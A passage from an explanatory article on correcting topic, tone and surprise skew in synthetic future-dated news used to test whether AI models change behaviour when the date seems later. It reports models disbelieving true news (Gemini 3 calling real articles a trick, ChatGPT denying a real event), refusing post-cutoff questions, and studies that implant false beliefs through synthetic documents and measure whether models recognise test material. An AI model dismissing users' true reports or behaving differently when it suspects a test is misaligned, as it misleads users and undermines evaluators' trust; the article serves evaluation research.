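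The longer prompts cost 38% more per item, but with them Yu and colleagues needed only 5% of the simple prompt's budget to train an equally good classifier. An evaluation may not save as much, because it needs enough stories to represent the news rather than enough to teach a classifier 26 labels. At these prices, 9,000 stories cost less than $10, so paying people to check the attributes probably costs more than generating the stories.

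A follow-up, *ProgGen* (Heng, Deng and colleagues, 2024), found that the choice of attributes matters. GPT-3.5 wrote about 1,500 news sentences to train a program that recognises the names of people, places and organisations. On Reuters articles, the program's F1 score was 72.0 when its training sentences came from a simple prompt. Specifying a topic and a style lowered the score by 2.8 points, while requiring names from a list prepared for the story's topic raised it by 3.6. A list of names with no link to the topic lowered it by 0.8. Either kind of requirement raised the cost of the sentences from $0.10 to $0.24.

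Lists of names have an obvious advantage when the task is to recognise names, and the score doesn't measure closeness to real news. Still, the result suggests that giving the model invented councillors, companies and towns to suit each story could remedy the near absence of proper nouns in Llama 3's negative headlines. Using invented names also avoids putting real people in invented scandals.

Tone can also be an attribute. For product reviews, Yu and colleagues drew the customer's experience from five levels between "worst" and "excellent". A similar scale for news, from catastrophe through mild setback to good news, could restore the mildly bad stories if a generator leaves them out. The levels would again need to match their shares in real news for each topic, rather than being drawn equally often.

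### Raising the temperature

Raising the temperature can't make the less likely of two options overtake the other. In the four-topic example from the previous section, local news made up 10% of the synthetic stories and technology 40%, while the real shares were 45% and 5%. If temperature acted directly on those shares, raising it without limit would bring all four to 25% and reduce the total variation distance from the real mix from 0.40 to 0.25. No temperature would do better, because local news would never exceed technology. In practice, temperature acts on every token, so the text would become nonsense long before the topics evened out.

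Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, measured a similar limit on survey questions. The task was to match the shares of Americans who chose each answer. Jo measured the error by Wasserstein distance, the average distance that probability has to move along the scale of answers. A Llama model with one billion parameters had an average error of 0.22. Using the best single temperature for all questions reduced it to 0.17. Using a separate temperature for each question reduced it to 0.11, but only because Jo used the true answers to choose the temperatures.

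Moderate changes in temperature have also done little for variety. In the New York Times experiment, when the temperature was raised from 1 to 2, the accuracy of the classifier trained on simple-prompt data rose only from 76.0% to 76.6%, and with AttrPrompt it fell from 81.3% to 79.5%. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) reports a word-association test on six models at temperatures of 0.9 to 1.2, in which each model's ten most frequent words made up an average of 25.5% of its output. Adjusting the models' weights to encourage less typical answers cut that share by 10.2 percentage points. On a test with paragraph-length answers, it reduced repetition within a model by only 5.5%, so its effect on articles might be modest.

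### Asking for several stories with probabilities

Temperature works on the model's existing probabilities, so it helps to know how post-training changed them. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that human raters prefer typical text even when it is no better. They tested this on 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct. Raters tended to find an answer more helpful if a base model gave it a higher probability. If α is the strength of this preference and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the base model, then the ideal result of preference training, among answers of equal quality, is

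P(answer after training) ∝ P(answer in base model)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β.

The estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65, depending on the base model. When α = β, γ is 2 and training squares every probability, as in the earlier invented example where technology crowded out local news.

Preference training is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Fortier and colleagues found that answers were already very similar before it began. But *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and preference training reduced it. The stage that reduces diversity may differ between model families, so a researcher who wants an earlier, more varied version of a generator has to test each family.

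Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no training. The user asks the model for several stories, such as five, with a probability for each, instead of a single story. They reason that the most typical answer to a request for one story is a stock story, while the most typical answer to a request for a distribution resembles the range of stories in the training text. On poems, stories and jokes, this method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as direct requests and recovered 66.8% of the base model's variety. More capable models benefited more. Quality fell when the researchers requested too many answers in one call, so they used small batches.

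Asking for probabilities may add little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares this method with a plain request for many answers. On simple questions, with up to 100 answers allowed, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possible answers with the plain request and 87.2% when also asked for probabilities. For a Llama model with eight billion parameters, the figures were 92.4% and 93.8%. Most of the gain over single requests may therefore come from asking for a list, because the model can then base each new answer on the earlier ones.

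The stated probabilities could still be useful if a program uses them to draw one story from each list. Keeping all five stories would give one rated at 40% the same weight as one rated at 5%. Jang and colleagues found that models can describe a distribution but not sample from it, and having a program do the drawing also avoids that weakness.

The distribution a model describes may be the wrong one for news. When Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name American states with probabilities, the probabilities it gave, averaged over ten trials, closely matched how often each state appeared in a large collection of web text. Direct requests for a state mostly returned California and Texas. Matching web text improves variety, but a generator that covered AI as often as the web does could still write far more about it than a regional newspaper does. The prompt can also ask for answers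 with a probability below 10%. That would produce rarer stories, but their frequency would depend on the researcher's threshold rather than on how often surprising things happen.

Using a base model avoids post-training, but examples in the prompt can narrow its output. Fortier and colleagues found that placing three well-known metaphors before the request made base models' metaphors converge. Nature-themed examples produced more metaphors about nature, and unusual examples moderately reduced the convergence. Showing a base model three real headlines to get it to write more could narrow its news in the same way. Drawing new examples for every prompt should limit this narrowing. Base models also follow instructions poorly, so a request for a mildly bad local story may not produce one.

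### Training the generator on real examples

Unlike adjusting the temperature, fine-tuning can change how a model ranks possible outputs by probability. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, 2026) fine-tuned four models of two to four billion parameters each on answers to three large opinion surveys. They measured variety by collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same question match. Before fine-tuning, three of the models had a median collision probability 1.6 to 2.9 times the human level. With more than about 3,000 training examples, all four came within 10% of the human level on all three surveys.

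Training on small sets could increase repetition. The fourth model started close to the human level, but early training raised its collision ratio to 2.22 on one survey before it recovered. In a separate test on programming problems, two of the models started with more variety than human programmers, and fine-tuning made them less varied. At least on these tasks, then, models don't always repeat themselves more than people do, and when they do, further training can reduce it.

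The right amount of variety doesn't guarantee the right topics. In the four-topic example, the chance that two real stories share a topic is

0.30² + 0.20² + 0.45² + 0.05² = 0.335.

A generator that swapped the last two shares, with 5% local news and 45% technology, would also have a collision probability of 0.335. Its collision ratio would be a perfect 1, although 40% of its stories would have to change topic to match the target. Skobelev and colleagues prove that a model close enough to the target distribution must have nearly the right collision probability, but the reverse doesn't hold.

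Matching one distribution sometimes helps with others. Jo fine-tuned the small Llama model on survey questions, and the average distance on questions it had not seen fell from 0.22 to 0.13. Jo also trained it on one topic at a time. Training on almost any topic improved the match on almost every other, and the largest gains were between related topics, such as politics and trust in institutions.

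Outside that format, the effects were unpredictable. After training on the surveys, the model did worse on multiple-choice tests of general knowledge. Jo also trained a version on short answers from the game show *Family Feud*, where players guess what 100 people said. That version did better on general knowledge, but it cut off about a third of its short stories and left the punchlines off jokes. Its total variation distance on *Family Feud* questions it had not seen was still 0.67, only seven points better than before.

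These results come from one very small model and mostly from multiple-choice tasks. They make it plausible that a generator trained on the right share of crime news would also improve on courts and policing. They give little reason to expect that correcting topics will correct tone or surprise, so each needs its own measurement.

Fine-tuning on news also teaches the generator what happened, which moves its knowledge cutoff later. If the articles are from 2025, any backtest has to use months after them. The model will also learn the topic mix of 2025, which may be wrong for 2029.

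### Weighting the finished stories

Weighting leaves the generator alone and corrects the collection. Each story's weight is its topic's real share divided by its synthetic share:

| Topic | Real share | Synthetic share | Weight | Stories in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 30% | 25% | 1.2 | 250 |
| Business | 20% | 25% | 0.8 | 250 |
| Local | 45% | 10% | 4.5 | 100 |
| Technology | 5% | 40% | 0.125 | 400 |

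The weighted shares match the real ones exactly, but precision suffers because 100 local stories now supply 45% of the result. The standard measure of this loss is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted stories that would give about the same precision:

(Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*² = 1,000² / (250 × 1.2² + 250 × 0.8² + 100 × 4.5² + 400 × 0.125²) ≈ 392.

The 1,000 weighted stories carry about as much information as 392 unweighted ones. The figure is lower if many of the local stories are near-copies of one another, as some of Llama 3's "Local" headlines were.

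Weights work directly when the model under test sees one story at a time, because the researcher can apply them to the results. They don't work on a page of news, since a story can't appear on it four and a half times. There are two ways around this:

- Draw 1,000 stories with replacement, in proportion to their weights. The 100 local stories would fill about 450 places, so the model under test would see many of them repeatedly.
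- Keep each story with a probability of its weight divided by 4.5. All of the local stories would survive, along with 27% of the politics, 18% of the business and 3% of the technology stories. Only about 222 of the 1,000 would remain, but none would repeat.

Generating the missing kinds of stories is usually better. In a set of 1,000 stories, replacing 350 technology stories with local ones and 50 business stories with political ones would match the real mix while keeping all stories equally weighted. That takes 400 new stories, or two-fifths of the set, which equals the total variation distance between the generated and real mixes.

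Weighting cannot add a kind of story that the generator never wrote. If the 100 local stories are all about schools and roads, a weight of 4.5 makes each one count 4.5 times but adds no stories about court hearings. A category with no synthetic stories cannot be weighted, because the formula would divide by zero.

Yu and colleagues tested SunGen, a method that gives generated examples learned weights according to their quality. On the New York Times data, it reached 75.8% accuracy, barely above the 75.5% for the simple prompt alone. Adding varied attributes to SunGen's prompts raised its accuracy to 81.7%. This is indirect evidence about topic skew because SunGen weights examples by quality rather than topic, but neither kind of weighting can add a story that was never generated.

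### Drawing shocks from historical rates

Surprises need a different remedy, because a generator that avoids unlikely events leaves few to weight upwards. One proposal is to have a program, rather than the generator, choose the shocks by drawing them at the historical rates of similar events. The researcher fixes these shocks, and the generator then writes the news. The article sets of Zheng and colleagues are a partial precedent for the writing step because they describe the consequences of fixed events, but the researchers did not draw those events at historical rates.

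The researcher first lists kinds of shock, such as a bank failure, a deadly earthquake or the sudden resignation of a head of government, and counts how often each occurred in the past few decades. If the listed shocks happened six times a year in total, the average is 0.5 a month. If they were also independent, about 61% of months would have no shock, 30% would have one and 9% would have two or more. Real shocks cluster, so a better program would first choose at random whether the month is part of a crisis, and use higher rates if it is.

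The program or the researcher sets the date, place and scale of each shock, basing the scale on the record of past events. These facts go into every relevant prompt so stories from the following weeks can refer to them. The reference corpus can show how quickly coverage of similar events declined. Fixing the facts in advance also makes it possible to check whether the generator has softened them, for example by lowering a death toll.

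Small surprises can work the same way. The program could give each scheduled council vote a 15% chance of being postponed, as in the earlier example, and the generator would report the result.

The topic shares must allow for the shocks, because real averages already include them. If disasters take up 2% of the news in four months out of five and 22% in the fifth, the average is 6%. Adding floods to a collection that already gives disasters 6% every month would produce too much disaster news overall, and the quiet months would have 6% instead of 2%.

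Historical rates are uncertain for the rarest events. Three cases in 30 years suggest a rate of 0.1 a year, but the true rate could plausibly be between 0.02 and 0.29. Running the evaluation with a low, a middle and a high rate would show whether this uncertainty affects the results. The list also can't include kinds of events that have never happened, and some of the most surprising news of 2029 may be about such events.

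### Right totals, wrong combinations

A collection can have the right share of every topic and every tone and still pair them wrongly. In this invented example, 60% of stories are local and half are negative in both collections:

| Kind of story | Real stories per 100 | Synthetic stories per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Local, negative | 40 | 20 |
| Local, positive | 20 | 40 |
| Technology, negative | 10 | 30 |
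| Technology, positive | 30 | 10 |

Two-thirds of the real local stories are negative, but only a third of the synthetic ones are. Technology stories have the opposite error, so the two cancel out in the totals. Weights based on topic alone or tone alone would therefore all equal 1 and change nothing. Weights for the four combinations of topic and tone would correct both errors, but they would reduce the effective sample from 100 stories to about 55.

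Drawing attributes independently can produce faulty combinations. AttrPrompt combined subjects and continents at random, and one of its stories describes a federal budget proposal in Japan, which isn't a federation. The simple prompt also produced faulty combinations. North America was far more common than Oceania in real tennis stories but less common in the generated ones, even though both collections leaned towards North America overall. Skobelev and colleagues cite work showing the same problem in survey research, where simulated respondents matched the totals of real surveys but not the relationships between answers.

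Weighting every combination soon becomes impractical. Ten topics, five levels of tone and three levels of surprise make 150 combinations. A collection of 1,000 stories would average fewer than seven per combination, and many combinations would have none.

A simpler approach is to copy the combinations from real articles. A program picks a real article at random and gives the generator only its labels, such as "local, transport, mildly negative, unsurprising". The generator writes a new story to fit them, perhaps about a bus route that loses its evening service. Over many draws, the labels will occur together as often as they do in the reference corpus. This is also a proposal, and it can preserve only the relationships between labelled features.

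### A recommended order

Shocks change the topic mix, and the topic mix changes the average tone, so it makes sense to correct them in that order:

1. Run a backtest with the intended prompt to find out which skews exceed the noise floor. Leave the others alone.
2. Split the reference corpus in half, one half for setting targets and the other for the final check.
3. Draw the shocks and the outcomes of scheduled events with a program, and fix their details.
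4. Decide how much space coverage of the shocks takes up. Fill the rest with label combinations from ordinary stories in the first half of the corpus.
5. Generate the stories, with invented names and places that suit each one. If they repeat, request several candidates at a time and let a program choose.
6. Remove duplicates, label the stories again and check the combinations as well as the totals. A story's requested label is not proof of what the generator wrote.
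7. Generate more stories for any combination that is too rare. Use weights only for the small differences that remain, and report the effective sample size.
8. Compare the result with the second half of the corpus, then repeat the whole procedure for another past month.

Fine-tuning costs more and can damage the model's other abilities, so it is worth using only if the generator's stories still don't match the labels in step 6. If a story has the wrong tone, generating a new one from a corrected prompt is safer than having a model revise it, since repeated revision may make the text look more synthetic.

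## Does correcting the skew make an evaluation valid?

Correcting the skew removes one source of error from an evaluation. But the corrected text was still written by a language model, and the model under test may react to that rather than to the date.

### How skew can imitate an effect of date

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model becomes more cautious when the date appears to be later. The model reads news stories one at a time and flags any that it thinks a person should check. Whatever the date, it flags 30% of technology stories and 5% of all others. The researcher shows it real news from before its cutoff, with 5% technology stories, and synthetic news dated 2029, with 40%. The flag rates are:

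- Real past news: 0.05 × 30% + 0.95 × 5% = 6.25%
- Synthetic future news: 0.40 × 30% + 0.60 × 5% = 15%

The rate more than doubles even though the date has no effect. A larger sample would only make the researcher more confident in the wrong conclusion.

Skew can also hide a real effect. If the 2029 date made the model less cautious, so that it flagged 10% of technology stories and 3.75% of others, the synthetic collection would have a flag rate of 6.25%, the same as the real past news, and the researcher would see no change.

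Correcting the topic mix, for example by resampling, solves the problem in both cases, as does comparing technology stories only with technology stories. But these remedies work only if the model is responding to topic. Suppose it instead flags 4% of stories that name a person or place and 12% of stories that don't. If 90% of the real stories contain names but only 10% of the synthetic ones do, the model will flag 4.8% of the real stories and 11.2% of the synthetic ones, even when the topics match. The researcher could add names to the synthetic stories, but other differences would remain, since a classifier given the whole text can usually still distinguish generated news from real news.

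### Crossing the source with the date

The original comparison changes two things at once, the date of the news and its source. A better design uses four collections, so that each source appears with dates on both sides of the cutoff of the model under test. In the technology example, the flag rates would be:

| | Dated before the cutoff | Dated after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Real news | 6.25% | 6.25% |
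| Synthetic news | 15% | 15% |

The researcher compares the two rates within each row. They are the same in both rows here, so there is no sign that the date has an effect. The 8.75-percentage-point gap between the rows comes from the source, and in this example it is entirely topic skew.

If a later date raised the flag rate by four points, the right-hand column would show 10.25% and 19%. The original comparison, between real past news and synthetic future news, would give a difference of 12.75 points. A reader needs both rows to see that four of those points come from the date and 8.75 from the source.

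The news within a row still has to be alike apart from its date. The two synthetic collections therefore need to match each other in topic, tone and surprise, even if neither matches real news. A generator may write more about technology when prompted for 2029 news than for 2024 news, which would bring the skew back. Real news also changes over time, so the researcher may have to weight the real row to balance subjects such as AI.

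The simplest way to match the synthetic collections is to write each story once and give it two dates. The flood barrier story could be dated 14 March 2024 in one copy and 14 March 2029 in the other. Topic and style would then be the same in both copies, so they couldn't explain a difference in the model's behaviour. But a stated date may have only a slight effect, as in the verb-tense tests by van Adrichem and colleagues, so a null result might only mean that the model made little use of the date.

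The rows can also disagree. If the flag rate rises by four points in the synthetic row and stays level in the real one, chance may explain part of the difference. With 1,000 independent stories in each collection, the standard error of the difference between the two changes is about two points. Timing could also contribute, because the real news can be only months past the cutoff while the synthetic news is years past it. A problem with the synthetic news from before the cutoff could also cause the disagreement.

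### Invented news from a past the model remembers

An invented front page for 2019 might report the resignation of a prime minister who stayed in office. The model under test was trained on a great deal of text about 2019 and may detect the error. Its training data contains no news from 2029, so a resignation invented for that year would contradict much less of that data. The two synthetic collections would therefore differ in how much they conflict with the model's training data as well as in their dates.

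*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that this matters. It studied how deeply models accept false facts, mainly by fine-tuning a model on thousands of synthetic documents, including news articles and textbooks, that all treat one false claim as true. Some of these false claims concerned events from before the model's cutoff, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson rejecting a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022. Others concerned later events, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025.

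In one test, the researchers trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of a small Llama model to separate true claims from false ones. The classifiers caught two of the five false events from before the cutoff and none of those from after it. This fits the idea that invented past events conflict with what the model has already learned, but two cases are very little evidence. Slocum and colleagues also caution that a classifier may detect a quirk of the training documents rather than the model's disbelief.

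The conflict should be worst for famous subjects. Zheng and colleagues estimated how well known a fact is by counting the Wikipedia pages that mention both of the things it connects. In one older dataset of altered facts, 38% of the pairs in the original facts appear together on at least 1,000 pages, compared with 0.4% of the pairs in Zheng and colleagues' future events. After fine-tuning on altered versions of such well-known facts, Llama 3.1 8B answered only 18% of questions about related facts correctly. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to contradictions with the model's existing knowledge, though a small model may also do badly on such questions for other reasons.

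Using low-profile local stories reduces the problem. A model's training data probably doesn't cover a particular county's 2019 vote on a flood barrier, so an invented vote wouldn't contradict anything the model learned. All four collections would need the same kind of story, because putting local stories only in the weak one would create a new topic skew. The result would then apply to minor local news and might not hold for major news about wars and elections.

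### Does the model recognise invented news?

News can look invented even if it contradicts nothing. Even if a model can detect this when asked, that doesn't show that detecting it changes the model's behavior.

Zhang and Stadie (2026) measured both in *One Fabrication Is Enough*. They tested four recent models on 195 sets of five news passages, in which a fabricated article appeared among genuine news from after the models' cutoffs. They showed the models each passage on its own, gave the date and asked whether the passage was fabricated.

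| Model | Fabricated passages called fabricated | Genuine passages called fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 91.8% | 19.9% |
| GPT-5.6 | 100% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 68.1% |
| All four | 97.9% | 45.7% |

The models caught almost every fabrication but also rejected nearly half of the real news. At these rates, if half the passages in a collection were fabricated, about a third of those rejected would be real. The models did much better at comparing passages. When Zhang and Stadie told them that exactly one of the five passages in a set was fabricated, they identified it in 94% of sets, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

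These fabricated articles may stand out more than ordinary synthetic news because they were written to push a forecast in a chosen direction. Zhang and Stadie attribute the false alarms to the models' inability to check events after their cutoffs. But all the genuine passages came from after the cutoffs, so the test can't separate this explanation from a general tendency to answer "yes" when asked whether something is fabricated. Adding genuine news from before the cutoffs would help distinguish the two.

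The models could recognise fabricated articles but still relied on them when their task was to forecast share prices. Zhang and Stadie had a language model read the reasoning behind each forecast. In the simplest forecasting system, the fabricated event was the stated reason for 95% of the forecasts, and only 6% included any doubt that the event was real.

Similarly, Slocum and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B rated most of a sample of 40 synthetic documents as looking highly synthetic, yet training on such documents still changed its beliefs. They also tried adding a label at the top of each document to tell models that it was synthetic and meant to make them believe something false. This barely weakened belief in the more plausible claims, although the models easily identified the label when asked about it.

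Instructions to pretend had a much larger effect. A model trained on chats that told it to act as if a false claim were true didn't believe the claim afterwards. If the same holds for news in a prompt, it may matter little whether the model notices that a story is synthetic, but a lot whether it treats the whole task as role play. This is an inference from training to prompting, and the two can differ. In the same study, models that learned a false claim from a prompt used it in ordinary tasks but often dropped it when told to examine it critically.

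Making the text look more realistic is hard because models differ in what they rate as realistic. Slocum and colleagues had a model revise the synthetic documents, partly to remove obvious signs such as unfilled placeholders for names. The revision hardly changed the original Llama model's ratings. The fine-tuned models rated the revised documents as slightly more realistic, but Claude 4 Sonnet rated them as more synthetic. A researcher should therefore use ratings from the model under test, since another model's ratings may change in the opposite direction.

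Words that express surprise are one sign of synthetic text, and were much more common in the synthetic documents than in ordinary web text. A generated news story might call a council's vote "stunning" when nothing about it was unlikely, and adding more surprising events would not fix that. Slocum and colleagues recommend checking that the generator doesn't describe its claims as surprising.

To test whether recognition affects an evaluation, the researcher can ask the model to rate each story's realism in a separate conversation, since asking first in the same one might make it treat every story as suspect. If the model flags stories it rated real and stories it rated invented equally often, recognition is probably not affecting the result. If the rates differ, topic could still be the reason, because the model may rate technology stories as less realistic and also be more likely to flag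 them for their content. A cleaner test is to tell the model, in a random half of the trials, that the news is invented. A change in the flag rate would show that treating the news as fictional can affect the behaviour.

### When true news looks invented

Models have also treated true news as fiction. Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’ after refusing to believe it* describes a test by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in November 2025, a day before Google released Gemini 3. The model kept answering that the year was 2024. When Karpathy showed it news articles, images and search results from 2025, it replied that he was trying to trick it. According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, the model accepted the date once it had access to real-time information.

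The blog post *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes a less confrontational case, in which the model was asked to edit a nonfiction article about recent AI events. The summary of its reasoning called the article a "purely fictional scenario with 2025 as the date", and the model then edited the text for flow and clarity. Another post, *Gemini's hypothetical present*, quotes reasoning in which Gemini interpreted a request made in 2026 as asking for a "future forecast" written as current news. The post reports that the model nearly always reached a reasonable answer, but only after working through an elaborate hypothetical.

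A better-known example followed the United States' capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. When a *Wired* journalist asked about it hours later, ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen", according to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI chatbots can search the web so why don't they*. Marcus, in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, adds that ChatGPT attributed the confusion to sensational headlines and misinformation. Perplexity also got the news wrong, while Claude and Google's chatbot did not. This case is less relevant to an evaluation that supplies the news, because the journalist asked ChatGPT a question without showing it a report.

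All of these cases drew public attention because they were strange, so they can't show how often models disbelieve true news. Zhang and Stadie's figure of 46% is better evidence, although their question encouraged models to be suspicious.

A model may also fail to use new information even when it doesn't judge the information false. Zheng and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B relevant facts about their invented events in the prompt, and it still declined to answer 73% of the questions. In one test by Slocum and colleagues, the original Llama 3.3 70B refused to answer about half of the questions about events after its cutoff. Evaluators who count refusals as caution would record them as an effect of date, so they should report refusals separately.

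True news can be less believable to a model than invented news because real events are sometimes very unlikely. Slocum and colleagues chose surprising events from after the cutoff, such as the fall of Syria's Assad government, and wrote false versions in which those events never happened. The model often gave answers consistent with the false versions even before it was trained on them. The researchers attributed this to how surprising the true events were.

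Adding surprises to synthetic news could therefore make it more realistic but less convincing to the model under test. How many to include depends on the purpose of the evaluation. If the researcher wants to know how an old model would handle the actual news of 2029, the news should contain a realistic number of surprises, because the model's disbelief is part of what the researcher is measuring. If the researcher wants to see what the model does when it believes the year is 2029, a page with fewer surprises may work better, provided that the page with the earlier date has equally few.

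### Real news from after the cutoff

A researcher can avoid generated text by using real news published after the model's cutoff. The choice of outlets can still skew the topics, but the events and the writing are real. Like a backtest, this approach covers only the months between the cutoff and today.

The researcher also has to check that the news is new to the model. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), which had a language model judge AI-generated false claims, began with 20 real events. The researchers asked the model when each event happened, whether it had reliable knowledge of it and what specific facts it could recall. Its answers showed prior knowledge of 12 events, so the researchers excluded them.

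A model can have grounds for judging claims about an event it doesn't know. Of the 240 false claims in the final set, the researchers classed 108 as claims the model had no basis for judging and 122 as claims it could assess from general knowledge. For the 2024 World Economic Forum in Davos, the model had no basis for judging only 17% of the claims, because conspiracy theories about the forum predate the model's cutoff. For the Paris Olympics and three other events, the share was 55% to 63%. A model can also be wrong about what it knows, so questions with checkable answers, like those of Pęzik and colleagues, are a useful addition.

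Real news soon enters training data, so each new model has to be tested on newer news. Zheng and colleagues note this problem with datasets built from changes between 2021 and 2023. Using newer news each time makes models hard to compare. If one model flags 6% of stories from March and its successor flags 9% of stories from September, the difference could come from the models or from the news in those months. Synthetic events avoid this problem as long as developers don't train on them, so publishing the full collection online could also shorten the time it stays useful.

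Real news and corrected synthetic news are most useful together. For months after the cutoff that have already passed, the researcher can show the model both and compare its behaviour. Similar flag rates would be direct evidence that the correction was good enough for this model and this task, even if a classifier could still tell the collections apart. The comparison needs a large sample. With flag rates near 6% and 1,000 independent stories of each kind, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about two percentage points. Reducing it to one point takes about 4,500 of each.

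If the rates differ, the researcher could subtract the gap from the result for 2029, but this assumes the gap stays the same for later dates. The researcher could also take real local stories from after the cutoff and change their dates to 2029. These stories weren't in the model's training data, and no generator has influenced their topics, tone or style. But they would still contain the prices, officials and technology of 2026, so this works best for short items in which little would have changed, such as a report of a county's delayed vote.
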